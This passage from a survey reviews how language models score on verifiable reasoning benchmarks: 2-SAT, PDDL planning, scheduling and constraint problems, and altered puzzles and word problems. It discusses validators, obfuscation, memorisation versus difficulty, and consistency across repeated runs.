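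Llama answered "satisfiable" on 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas, which confirms that its perfect verdicts on the satisfiable ones came from a bias toward that answer. The reasoning models made this mistake less often, from 10.5% of the time for Qwen3-Next to 34% for QwQ, but they still got worse as the loops grew. Between five and 100 clauses, accuracy fell from 100% to 77% for Qwen3-Next and from 92% to 40% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B never ran out of tokens in this study, and when it failed, it usually settled on the wrong verdict.

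Other failures did come from the token limit. Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its limit on 30% of all prompts, and Es-sebbani and colleagues counted those answers as wrong. Each setting also used only ten formulas, in six wordings each, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

These results are much worse than R1's near-perfect score on 2-SAT or GPT-5's consistency up to 50 variables. The models here are weaker, but the formulas also differ. Hazra et al. and Zhang et al. started from random formulas, which can contain short contradictions, while the loops here are long by design. Performance on 2-SAT seems to depend on which formulas a test contains.

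Accuracy also shifted with changes that didn't alter the logic. Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in every family and made the formulas with free variables easier. Adding clauses about unrelated variables lowered accuracy in most families. The choice among the six fixed sentence patterns made little difference, but rewriting the clauses as scenes from a detective, spy or heist story lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The models therefore got many answers wrong because they misread the rules before trying to solve the problem.

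Asking a model for an assignment lets a program check a claimed solution against each clause, but it doesn't help check a claim that no solution exists. Hazra, Zhang, Verma and Es-sebbani and their colleagues all accepted the answer "unsatisfiable" without proof. For unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas, a test could also ask for the loop of implications that shows the contradiction, and a program could check each step against a clause. Hard unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas may have no proof short enough for a model to write down.

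## Plans and schedules checked by machine, from GPT-3.5 to 2026

In a planning task, a model has to write out every action that leads from a starting state to a goal, and a program can check each one. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a plan of 200 actions can't be right by luck. In 2024, standard models still often failed to rearrange five blocks. By 2026, a reasoning model was solving slightly more tasks than the best conventional planning programs on a set of competition-style problems, although its lead depended on which kinds of task the set included.

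### One illegal step

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these tasks in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). In Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time, the only precondition for putting a block down is that the hand is holding it. The effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

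*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a yellow block sits on an orange one and a red block sits on a blue one. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the red one, which can be done in four actions.

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Hand empty, yellow on orange, nothing on yellow | Hand holds yellow, nothing on orange |
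| Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up orange | Hand empty, orange on the table, nothing on orange | Hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange, nothing on red | Orange on red, hand empty |

The plan validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks each action's preconditions against the current state, then checks that the goal holds at the end. If a model's plan omits putting down the yellow block, the hand is still full when the plan calls for picking up the orange block, so the validator rejects the whole plan, even though the other three actions are right. The standard validator, VAL, also reports the first failing step and the preconditions it violates (*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, 2026).

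A validator can check a plan without a reference answer. GPT-4 used six actions in this example because it unnecessarily moved the red block to the table, but its plan still counted as correct. Researchers call this satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, whereas optimal planning in this example would require a plan with the fewest actions.

### Standard models and o1 on Blocksworld

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld tasks, with only three to five blocks each. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34% of them and the older InstructGPT-3 for 7%. In another test, Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 a task with its correct plan, then gave it the same task with the goals in a different order. Copying the plan would have been enough, but GPT-4 failed 23% of the time.

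The benchmark also includes obfuscated tasks, which replace the meaningful names in a problem with misleading words or random strings but leave the logic unchanged. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, a program that searches for a plan, because it doesn't use the meanings of names. If a language model does much worse on the obfuscated version, it probably relied partly on the familiar names.

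Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues ran these tests on o1-preview within weeks of its release (*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, 2024). Each score for standard models is the best any of them achieved.

| Test | Best standard model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, a published obfuscation | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with new random names | 0% | 37.3% |

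o1-preview was the first model to make real progress on the obfuscated tasks, but it clearly did better with familiar names. Some of the drop from 98% to 37% may have another cause, since the tasks with random names also came in a different prompt format. Longer plans were a problem even with ordinary names. On 110 Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 24%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28.

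A hundred tasks cost about $42 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved every task in the table, taking about a tenth of a second for each.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and the 2026 version of the paper includes newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains (types of task) from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the tasks in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

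Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. GPT-4.1, a standard model, solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The table shows results for tasks with ordinary names before each slash and for obfuscated tasks after it.

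| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic: a lift takes passengers to their floors | 45 | 27 / 14 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
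| Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 31 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 38 / 34 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 16 / 9 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 157 / 93 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. A different choice of domains could easily have reversed the ranking. The three planners also have different strengths, and using the best one for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

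The models still trail in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, probably for different reasons. Miconic is easy in principle because the lift can take passengers one at a time, and all three planners solved every task. But with up to 470 passengers, a plan can take more than 1,000 steps. To get half of its 1,000-step plans right, a model could make only about one mistake per 1,400 steps, assuming mistakes are independent. GPT-5 did produce one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, so length alone doesn't always cause failure.

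In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. One careless push can make a task impossible, so the player has to plan ahead. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The gap is widest in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 tasks and the planner LAMA solved 34. The Rovers tasks have up to 29 rovers, and LAMA's longest plan took 1,194 steps, so coordination and plan length may both make these tasks hard for Gemini.

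A model can also use knowledge that a planner lacks. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal arrangement. This wastes moves, but it always works and needs hardly any search. The planners had to search for a plan using only the task description. Gemini's higher Blocksworld score matters to anyone who needs a valid plan, but it doesn't show that Gemini is better at searching.

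Gemini attempted each task only once, so the study can't show whether it would solve the same 245 tasks again, and differences of a few tasks may be chance. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and it is hard to see why random names would help.

### What the random names hide

Obfuscation reduced GPT-4.1's score from 20 to zero. R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. Two years earlier, obfuscation had caused nearly complete failure.

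A model might recognise a famous domain even without its names, so Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini's reasoning traces. Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It lost a net seven tasks in each group of four domains, whereas one would expect a larger drop in the unrecognised group if recognition had kept its scores up.

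This is fairly good evidence that Gemini can plan from rules with meaningless names, but it isn't conclusive. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* notes that Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Gemini may therefore have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it. Random names also leave a domain's structure intact, and Gemini may have trained on that structure. Newly invented domains would be a stricter test, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* includes two, one about balancing loads and one about hospital beds.

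A model may score lower on obfuscated tasks for reasons other than having relied on the names to plan. Gemini wrote far more reasoning tokens on these tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may have caused some of its failures.

### Reasoning training or a newer base model

Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training probably explains the rise from GPT-4.1's 20 tasks to GPT-5's 205. But GPT-5 is also a newer model, and the two may differ in size, data and much else. The study didn't run one hybrid model with thinking on and off, or include DeepSeek-V3 for comparison with R1.

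R1's results provide some indirect evidence that reasoning training accounts for most of the jump from almost no tasks to about 160. R1 solved 157 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, even though R1's base model is older than the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in the test. A newer base therefore can't explain the gap, although the models come from different companies and differ in other ways.

The later gains are harder to attribute. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, but both reason before they answer, so the improvement could come from a better base model, more or better reasoning training, or both.

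*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled comparison, though it uses questions about planning rather than whole plans. It tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, in several sizes and with thinking off and on, on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Thinking and larger size both helped with questions about individual steps, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Neither helped much with reachability (whether something can ever become true) or landmarks (facts that every successful plan must make true at some point).

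With thinking on, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model correctly answered 93% of the questions about checking a plan, 76% of those about the next state, 57% of those about which facts are reachable, and 7% of those about which actions are reachable. When Huang and colleagues gave it a verified list of everything reachable, its score on the questions about facts rose to 70%, so part of the difficulty was producing the list.

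The worked examples in the prompt changed along with the thinking setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. The largest models also had only 27 billion parameters. The comparison still fits the pattern in the planning results. Writing a valid plan mostly requires keeping track of what each action does, which reasoning and larger models both help with, while a reachability question is about every possible plan at once.

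### Schedules, routes and budgets

The early results on scheduling were uneven. In the 2024 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, the smaller o1-mini solved 96% of a set of graph-colouring problems, compared with 16% for GPT-4, and 94% of calendar problems. o1-preview solved 4% of the problems that involved planning trips between cities, fewer than the standard model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 200 business problems, 20 in each of ten domains. In a facility-location problem, for example, the model must choose which warehouses to open and which customers each should serve, subject to limits on capacity and distance and rules such as "if this warehouse opens, that one must open too". The models had to give their decisions without running a solver. A program then checked every constraint and recalculated the cost or profit.

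Tso and colleagues counted an answer as feasible if it satisfied every constraint, and as optimal if it also came within 0.1% of the best possible value, which the solver Gurobi had proved. GPT-5.2-pro did best, with 65% of its answers feasible and 30.5% optimal. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of feasible answers, 44.5%, and 8.5% of its answers were optimal.

| Domain | Feasible, average of six models | Feasible, best model | Optimal, average of six models |
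|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Production mix | 83% | 95% | 57% |
| Order fulfilment | 79% | 90% | 11% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 77% | 95% | 34% |
| Shift scheduling | 71% | 85% | 43% |
| Investment portfolio | 67% | 70% | 10% |
| Vehicle routing | 42% | 80% | 0% |
| Bin packing | 27% | 70% | 14% |
| Project planning | 8% | 25% | 3% |
| Crew assignment | 1% | 5% | 0% |

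The overall scores depend heavily on the last two rows, project planning and crew assignment. Without them, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility would be 81%. In project planning, nearly every model gave tasks too little time on nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues describe this as a misunderstanding of how durations work in the problem. The models may have used a different convention for counting time. A three-week task that starts in week 1 ends in week 3 if the first and last weeks both count, but in week 4 if the length is the end minus the start. A model that used the wrong convention throughout would fail almost every problem, however well it reasoned about the rest, and its schedules would still be unusable in practice.

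Other failures were less ambiguous. In vehicle routing, models often drew up sensible routes that ignored customers' delivery times. In 18 of the 1,200 runs, the model used its whole output budget on reasoning and gave no answer. Models also misreported their results. GPT-5.2-pro stated the wrong cost or profit for its solution on 22 of the 200 problems, in one case giving 2.3 times the true value.

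All six models reasoned before answering, so ConstraintBench shows how reliable reasoning models are on such problems but not how much the reasoning adds.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) used 1,132 larger problems from established scheduling libraries. GPT-5.5 gave a feasible schedule for 56% of them. Its success rate was 98% on job shops, where each job has to visit several machines in a fixed order, but 4% on the largest single-mode project schedules, where each activity can be done in only one way. On university timetables it succeeded once in 21 attempts.

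However, feasible schedules can be easy to find. In a job shop, finishing each job before starting the next always gives one. GPT-5.5's feasible schedules were typically about 10% worse than the best known, but a few were so slow that the average was 741% worse. Counting how many schedules are feasible would not reveal these slow ones.

The other models in SCHEDBench did much worse, and GPT-5.4 scored only 3.7%. But Sharma and Sharma ran the models on their default settings, told them to output only the schedule, and left extended reasoning to future work. Vendors choose different defaults, so some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may come from how much each model reasoned before answering.

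### Finding the cheapest plan

Validating a plan shows that it works, but not that it is the shortest. For that, somebody has to show that no shorter plan exists. *Analysis of Optimality* gets around this with Blocksworld tasks in which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. The task is to dig out certain target blocks and stack them. Every block on top of a target costs two actions to remove, and every target after the first costs two actions to stack:

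shortest plan = 2 × (blocks covering targets) + 2 × (targets − 1)

In one task, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 targets. The planner LAMA and another planner that guarantees shortest plans both stopped solving tasks at about 25 targets, but they had only 60 seconds per task. About 58% of Gemini's plans on this set of tasks were valid, and it found an optimal plan for only 21% of the tasks. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes Gemini as tracking the optimum "with near-perfect precision".

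These tasks also suit a step-by-step method unusually well, because each target is in a different tower and the solver can deal with the towers one at a time. With two targets in each tower, Gemini produced valid plans about as often, but it found an optimal plan for only 10% of the tasks, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than optimal. Corrêa and colleagues, who tested only satisficing planning, say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

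### When no plan exists

A validator can't check the claim that a task is impossible. To test whether o1-preview could recognise such tasks, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding one requirement to each goal. Any arrangement of blocks can be reached from any other, so a Blocksworld goal is impossible only if it contradicts itself, for example by putting one block directly on two others. A solver can therefore detect this from the goal alone, without searching for a plan.

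o1-preview recognised 27% of these tasks as impossible. It gave an empty plan without explanation for 19% and a full plan, necessarily wrong, for the remaining 54%. With random names, it recognised only 16%, and it also called 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible. On an equal mix of solvable and impossible tasks, these rates would make its claim of impossibility right only 58% of the time, which is not much better than a coin flip. With ordinary names, it never called a solvable task impossible, so the claim was rare but trustworthy.

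*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a mix of solvable and impossible problems, which makes guessing easy to spot. Of the 329 combinatorial problems, 31% have no solution. For the rest, the model had to supply a solution, which a solver checked. Without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a problem was solvable 72% of the time but gave a fully correct answer only 18.5% of the time. Always answering "solvable" would have been right 69% of the time, and Sonnet leaned towards that answer, recognising only 17% of the impossible problems.

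GPT-5.5 got 79% of the verdicts and 67% of the full answers right, a much smaller gap. The scores are low partly because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. They also accepted "impossible" without a proof, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 31%, higher than Sonnet.

As with unsatisfiable formulas, some impossible tasks have short proofs that a benchmark could ask for. If a Sokoban box is stuck in a corner that isn't a target, the player can never push it out, so the task is impossible if every box needs a target. For other tasks, the only known proof may be a search through every state the player could reach. Judging by the reachability questions in Huang and colleagues' study, long reasoning is least likely to help with these searches. A valid plan for a solvable task isn't evidence that a model could carry one out.

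## Changed rules, changed wording and repeated runs

Researchers can alter a problem without changing its logic by giving it random names. They also replace a Sudoku's digits with letters, redraw its regions, add a rule, or change the numbers in a word problem. A program that applies the stated rules should do about as well on the altered version, unless the change made the problem harder, and should give the same answer when asked the same question again. If a model does much worse on the altered version, researchers often blame memorisation, meaning that the model learned either the answers to common puzzles or a routine that only works on them.

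That explanation calls for caution, because most alterations also make the problem harder. They enlarge the puzzle or require more search or more steps to solve it, and any of these can lower a score by itself.

### A Sudoku with an extra rule

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) alters ten kinds of puzzle. One change requires both diagonals of a Sudoku to contain every digit. In a four-by-four version, for example, every row, column, two-by-two box and main diagonal must contain each digit from 1 to 4 once.

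| Row | Puzzle | Ordinary rules only | All the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 2 | 3 · · · | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 3 | · · · · | 2 1 4 3 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 4 | · · · · | 4 3 2 1 | 2 1 4 3 |

In the top-left box, the cell next to the 3 must be 4. The diagonal from the top left then starts 1, 4, so its last two cells must be 2 and 3. Column 3 already has a 3, so the 2 goes in row 3 and the 3 in row 4, which determines the rest of the grid. The third column of the table shows a valid ordinary Sudoku, but its diagonal is 1, 4, 4, 1.

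This grid has six solutions under the ordinary rules, and the diagonals rule out five. Liang and colleagues built their puzzles the same way, with several solutions under the ordinary rules and only one under the new ones, so a model that ignores the new rule will usually fail. But these puzzles also need more empty cells than ordinary Sudokus, and the Z3 solver had to search more to solve them. A model could therefore score low because it overlooked the new rule or because the puzzles were too hard for it.

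### Ten games and 21 models

The full benchmark has 5,250 altered puzzles and 1,389 ordinary ones for comparison. Some altered puzzles have a larger grid or fewer starting values. Others have vaguer clues. For example, a logic-grid clue might put the dog owner somewhere to the right of the football fan instead of next door. The rest have a different form, different rules or no solution.

Liang and colleagues ran 21 models from 2025 on these puzzles, four times per puzzle. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, they reported average accuracy of about 64% on the ordinary puzzles and 35% on the altered ones. Every model did worse on the altered set, including GPT-5, the best closed model, and gpt-oss-120b, the best model with downloadable weights. MiniMax-M1 had the lowest scores. GPT-5's result is less precise than gpt-oss-120b's because the team could afford to test closed models on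 only five puzzles per subtask.

Kimi K2, the only one of the 21 models that wasn't a reasoning model, had the largest drop. It wrote out steps because the prompt told it to. One model is weak evidence, but the result was similar on obfuscated planning tasks, where the standard model GPT-4.1 failed every task it had solved before the obfuscation.

To separate the effects of the changes, Liang and colleagues fitted a regression for each game, using results from the models with downloadable weights. The table shows the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points. An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

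| Game | Larger search space | Vaguer or more tangled clues | New form | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario: fill a grid with 0s and 1s | −74 | −2* | | |
| Crypto: decode a cipher | −27 | | | |
| Tower of Hanoi | | | −23 | |
| Hitori: erase repeated numbers | −43 | | −4* | |
| Kakurasu: mark cells to match row and column totals | −26 | −12* | −8* | |
| Minesweeper: find the hidden mines | −25 | | 0* | −30 |
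| Navigation: find a route | | −10* | | −6* |
| Skyscraper: place buildings using clues about the view | | −2* | | −4 |
| Sudoku | −39 | | −23 | −14 |
| Zebra-type logic grid | | −34 | | |

Enlarging the search space usually reduced accuracy the most. The effects in Skyscraper were small partly because models already did badly on the ordinary version, which left little room for accuracy to fall. Even gpt-oss-120b solved only 41% of the ordinary five-by-five puzzles and 2% of the six-by-six ones.

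Liang and colleagues found that one alteration, hiding some of the clues in six-by-six Skyscraper puzzles, even raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from about 2% to 5%. Hiding clues can leave a puzzle with several valid solutions, which makes it easier to find one.

### Falling scores without unfamiliar rules

Models also fail abruptly when the rules stay the same and only the difficulty rises. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on standard puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind per level. On Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved all 15 puzzles of each kind at the first three levels and none at the fourth. A steep drop on HardcoreLogic's larger puzzles is therefore poor evidence of memorisation.

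Token limits can have the same effect. HardcoreLogic gave models with downloadable weights 32,768 tokens for reasoning and counted unfinished runs as wrong. Closed models had to fit their whole output into the same number of tokens. GPT-5 solved all the third-level Dominosa puzzles but used about 39,900 tokens on average, so under HardcoreLogic's limit it would have run out of tokens and failed at least one of them.

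Neither memorisation nor difficulty explains some results. On Solo, a version of Sudoku, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles labelled trivial, none of the five easy ones, all five normal ones and four of the five hard ones. It wrote only about 800 tokens on the easy puzzles, fewer than on the trivial ones. It may have misunderstood the task or the answer format on the easy puzzles, and with so few puzzles, one such misunderstanding could produce a score of zero.

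Newer models still lose accuracy on harder sets of questions. On the Chinese-language benchmark *HyperLogic* (2026), each of seven recent models scored at least 12 points lower on the main set than on the seed set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on the main set, with 77.6%. Again, the drop could be due to harder questions rather than memorisation.

### Letters, irregular regions and clusters of mines

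A cleaner test changes only the notation. One version of Minesweeper replaces the numbers 0 to 8 with letters, which had practically no effect on accuracy. The Hitori version uses a more awkward code, in which the number 1 becomes A in the first row and B in the second, so the model has to decode the grid before solving it. Accuracy fell by an estimated 4 points, a drop that chance could produce. If these models had been recalling particular boards, accuracy should have fallen much more. They may still have relied on a memorised method, since the same method works once the letters are decoded.

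Irregular Sudoku regions caused a larger loss. Each region must still contain every digit, but the regions are no longer three-by-three squares. The estimated loss was 23 points, or 52 when Liang and colleagues used only puzzles with a single kind of change. This may be the study's best evidence that models rely on habits from ordinary puzzles. But the team measured how unfamiliar the new forms were by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. Perplexity doesn't measure how much harder the irregular regions make the puzzle to solve.

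The models lost about 30 points on Minesweeper with a new rule, even though a conventional solver has less searching to do than in the ordinary game. Normally, a number shows how many mines are in the eight surrounding cells. Under the new rule, it shows how many clusters of mines there are, and mines that touch, even at a corner, belong to the same cluster. Three touching mines therefore give a 1 instead of a 3. Each number now gives less information, so Liang and colleagues added more numbers to keep the solution unique, which left the solver with fewer decisions to make.

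The paper attributes this to the limits of "simple pattern-matching". Another explanation is that each clue takes much more work to use under the cluster rule. A 1 with eight unknown neighbours allows eight arrangements of mines in the ordinary game, but 132 of the 256 possible arrangements under the cluster rule. A solver gets the rule already translated into a form it can use, and its decision count leaves out the work of applying the rule to each clue. A language model has to do that work in its written reasoning, with a chance of error each time. The result shows that a solver's search effort is a poor measure of difficulty for a model, as Verma's formulas also suggested, but it doesn't establish that the models had memorised the ordinary game.

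### How the altered puzzles went wrong

Liang and colleagues also sorted 50 wrong answers from each of four models into six types. The table compares the best open-weight model with the weakest model overall.

| Type of error | What happened | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The model misread the puzzle | 10% | 2% |
| Misapplied method | It understood the puzzle but used an unsuitable, often more common, method | 8% | 2% |
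| Brute force | It tried to search too many possibilities | 28% | 32% |
| Factual error | It made up a fact or deduction along the way | 38% | 24% |
| Over-verification | It reached the right answer but didn't give it in the end | 16% | 2% |
| Infinite repetition | It got stuck repeating the same passage | 0% | 38% |

Misapplied methods, the error type that best fits the memorisation account, make up only 8% of gpt-oss-120b's errors. Misapplied methods and misunderstandings together make up 18%. For Kimi K2, the two types make up 36% of errors in the published breakdown, although the paper's text describes them as roughly half. Both types were more common on altered puzzles than on ordinary ones, which suggests that unfamiliar rules caused some of the failures.

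These shares are rough. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each labelled the errors. Each error got the label that most of them chose, and people decided when all three differed. The models' agreement on the altered puzzles was 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Puzzles with no solution

HardcoreLogic includes 1,350 unsolvable puzzles. Two conflicting clues can be enough to make a puzzle unsolvable, as in a Skyscraper example. In Skyscraper, each row and column holds buildings of different heights, and a clue at the edge gives the number visible from there, since tall buildings hide shorter ones behind them. If all five buildings in a column are visible from the top, their heights must rise from top to bottom. Only the tallest is then visible from the bottom, so a clue of 3 there makes the puzzle impossible.

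The prompts told models how to report that a puzzle had no solution, so a model didn't have to invent an answer to satisfy the format. Closed models generally did better than those with downloadable weights. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B failed mostly because they reasoned to a false solution or ran out of tokens. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1 more often gave a solution they had not derived, or repeated themselves.

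A model can also answer "unsolvable" just because it failed to find a solution. Liang and colleagues checked whether the same four models' reasoning supported their correct "unsolvable" answers. They report that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B usually justified the answer, while MiniMax-M1 more often didn't. But agreement between labellers was only 0.27 overall and close to zero for Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M1, so the comparison between models is tentative. As with 2-SAT and Sokoban, a test could require the model to identify the contradiction, which here is the two Skyscraper clues.

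### One family, different numbers

Word problems make it easier to change a detail without changing the difficulty. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each of her brothers has seven sisters, because Alice is one too. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four versions of this problem with different numbers, none above seven. Each model received each version at least 30 times with each type of prompt.

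In 60 attempts at each version of the question, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and asking the model to think carefully first didn't remove it. GPT-4's success depended heavily on the numbers in the question, which an average over the four versions would not have shown.

The team also checked whether the models had trouble with arithmetic or family relationships. Control questions kept the same description of Alice's family but asked, for instance, how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question. The models answered the controls correctly whatever the numbers were. On the original question, they struggled to work out that Alice counts as one of her brother's sisters.

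Reasoning models were clearly more accurate than standard models on average, but the accuracy of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely between versions of these problems. Reasoning training can therefore raise average accuracy a lot without making a model equally dependable on equivalent questions. All three models date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the variation may be smaller in current models.

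Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the same models score so well on standard benchmarks because test questions leaked. As evidence, they compared how models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on versions of the Alice problem that were public before the model came out and on newer versions. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alice problems, and its scores rose from zero to strong on all the variations.

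The Llama experiment makes it harder to use variations to test for memorisation. Training on the problem made the model's scores steady across the different numbers, so steady scores may simply mean that a model has practised the problem. Swings in scores show that an irrelevant detail affects the answer, but they can also occur on a problem the model has never seen. To test for memorisation, researchers need to compare questions from before and after the model's training, as was attempted in the Claude comparison, and keep the difficulty the same.

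### Walking to the car wash

The tests so far state every rule, but people often leave out the obvious ones. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four leading models that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a follow-up test of 53 models, in which 42 gave the wrong answer on a single attempt and only five were right ten times out of ten.

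Li and colleagues turned the idea into 500 questions in which a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement. They asked 14 models each question ten times and counted a question as solved only if all ten answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 74.6%, and the average was 62.6%. Gemini was right on 86% of individual attempts.

Li and colleagues take the difference between the two scores as a sign of inconsistency, but Gemini was also consistent on most questions. It got all ten attempts right on about three-quarters of them and averaged about 45% on the rest. If it had an 86% chance on every question, it would get all ten attempts right on only about 22% of them. Its mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, as GPT-4o's were on particular retail tasks.

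A small hint, such as emphasising "my car", raised the average strict score from 59% to 75%. The models therefore often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. Telling models to list the necessary conditions before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on individual attempts from 82% to 88% and Llama 4 Scout's from 70% to 79%, but didn't help Gemini.

Twelve of the 14 models did worse when the hidden requirement was removed. For example, a person who only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash can walk there. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82% to 47% on questions changed in this way. A model that has learned to suspect a trick can get the original question right without noticing the requirement. Testing models on both versions reveals this, as it did with the satisfiability formulas.

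The study doesn't cleanly compare reasoning with direct answers, but one of its side experiments comes close. Li and colleagues measured whether six models favored "walk" or "drive" when they had written no reasoning. All six favored the wrong answer for every wording of the car wash question, and Qwen3.5-27B gave "walk" a probability above 90%. On the 500 questions, where the models could write an answer, Qwen3.5-27B had the second-best strict score, 72%. The questions differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to writing, but the zero scores clearly don't show how these models perform when they can work through a question.

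### Right on every attempt

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of elementary prompts, combines changed wording with repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations, with changes to details such as the wording, objects or layout. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones at the front that have no steam rising from them.

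The exam scores each family in two ways. Family pass@4 gives credit for at least one success within the family, while family pass^4 requires consistent success across its variations and repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model was GPT-6.2 Astra, with a family pass^4 of 92.4%.

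The top five models' family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, around the 85.8% average mentioned earlier. Occasional random slips could account for nearly all of the drop from their single-attempt scores, without any special weakness to rewording. If each attempt had a 96% to 98% chance of success, four independent attempts would all succeed 85% to 92% of the time. If four runs of all four prompts had to succeed, the figure would be only 52% to 72%.

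The exam is also only loosely related to logic puzzles. Its 52 "constraint satisfaction" prompts test whether a model follows strict instructions on what to write or avoid, not whether it can search for a solution. Most of the wrong answers were on visual prompts, so the overall score probably understates how reliable the best models are on equally simple written questions.

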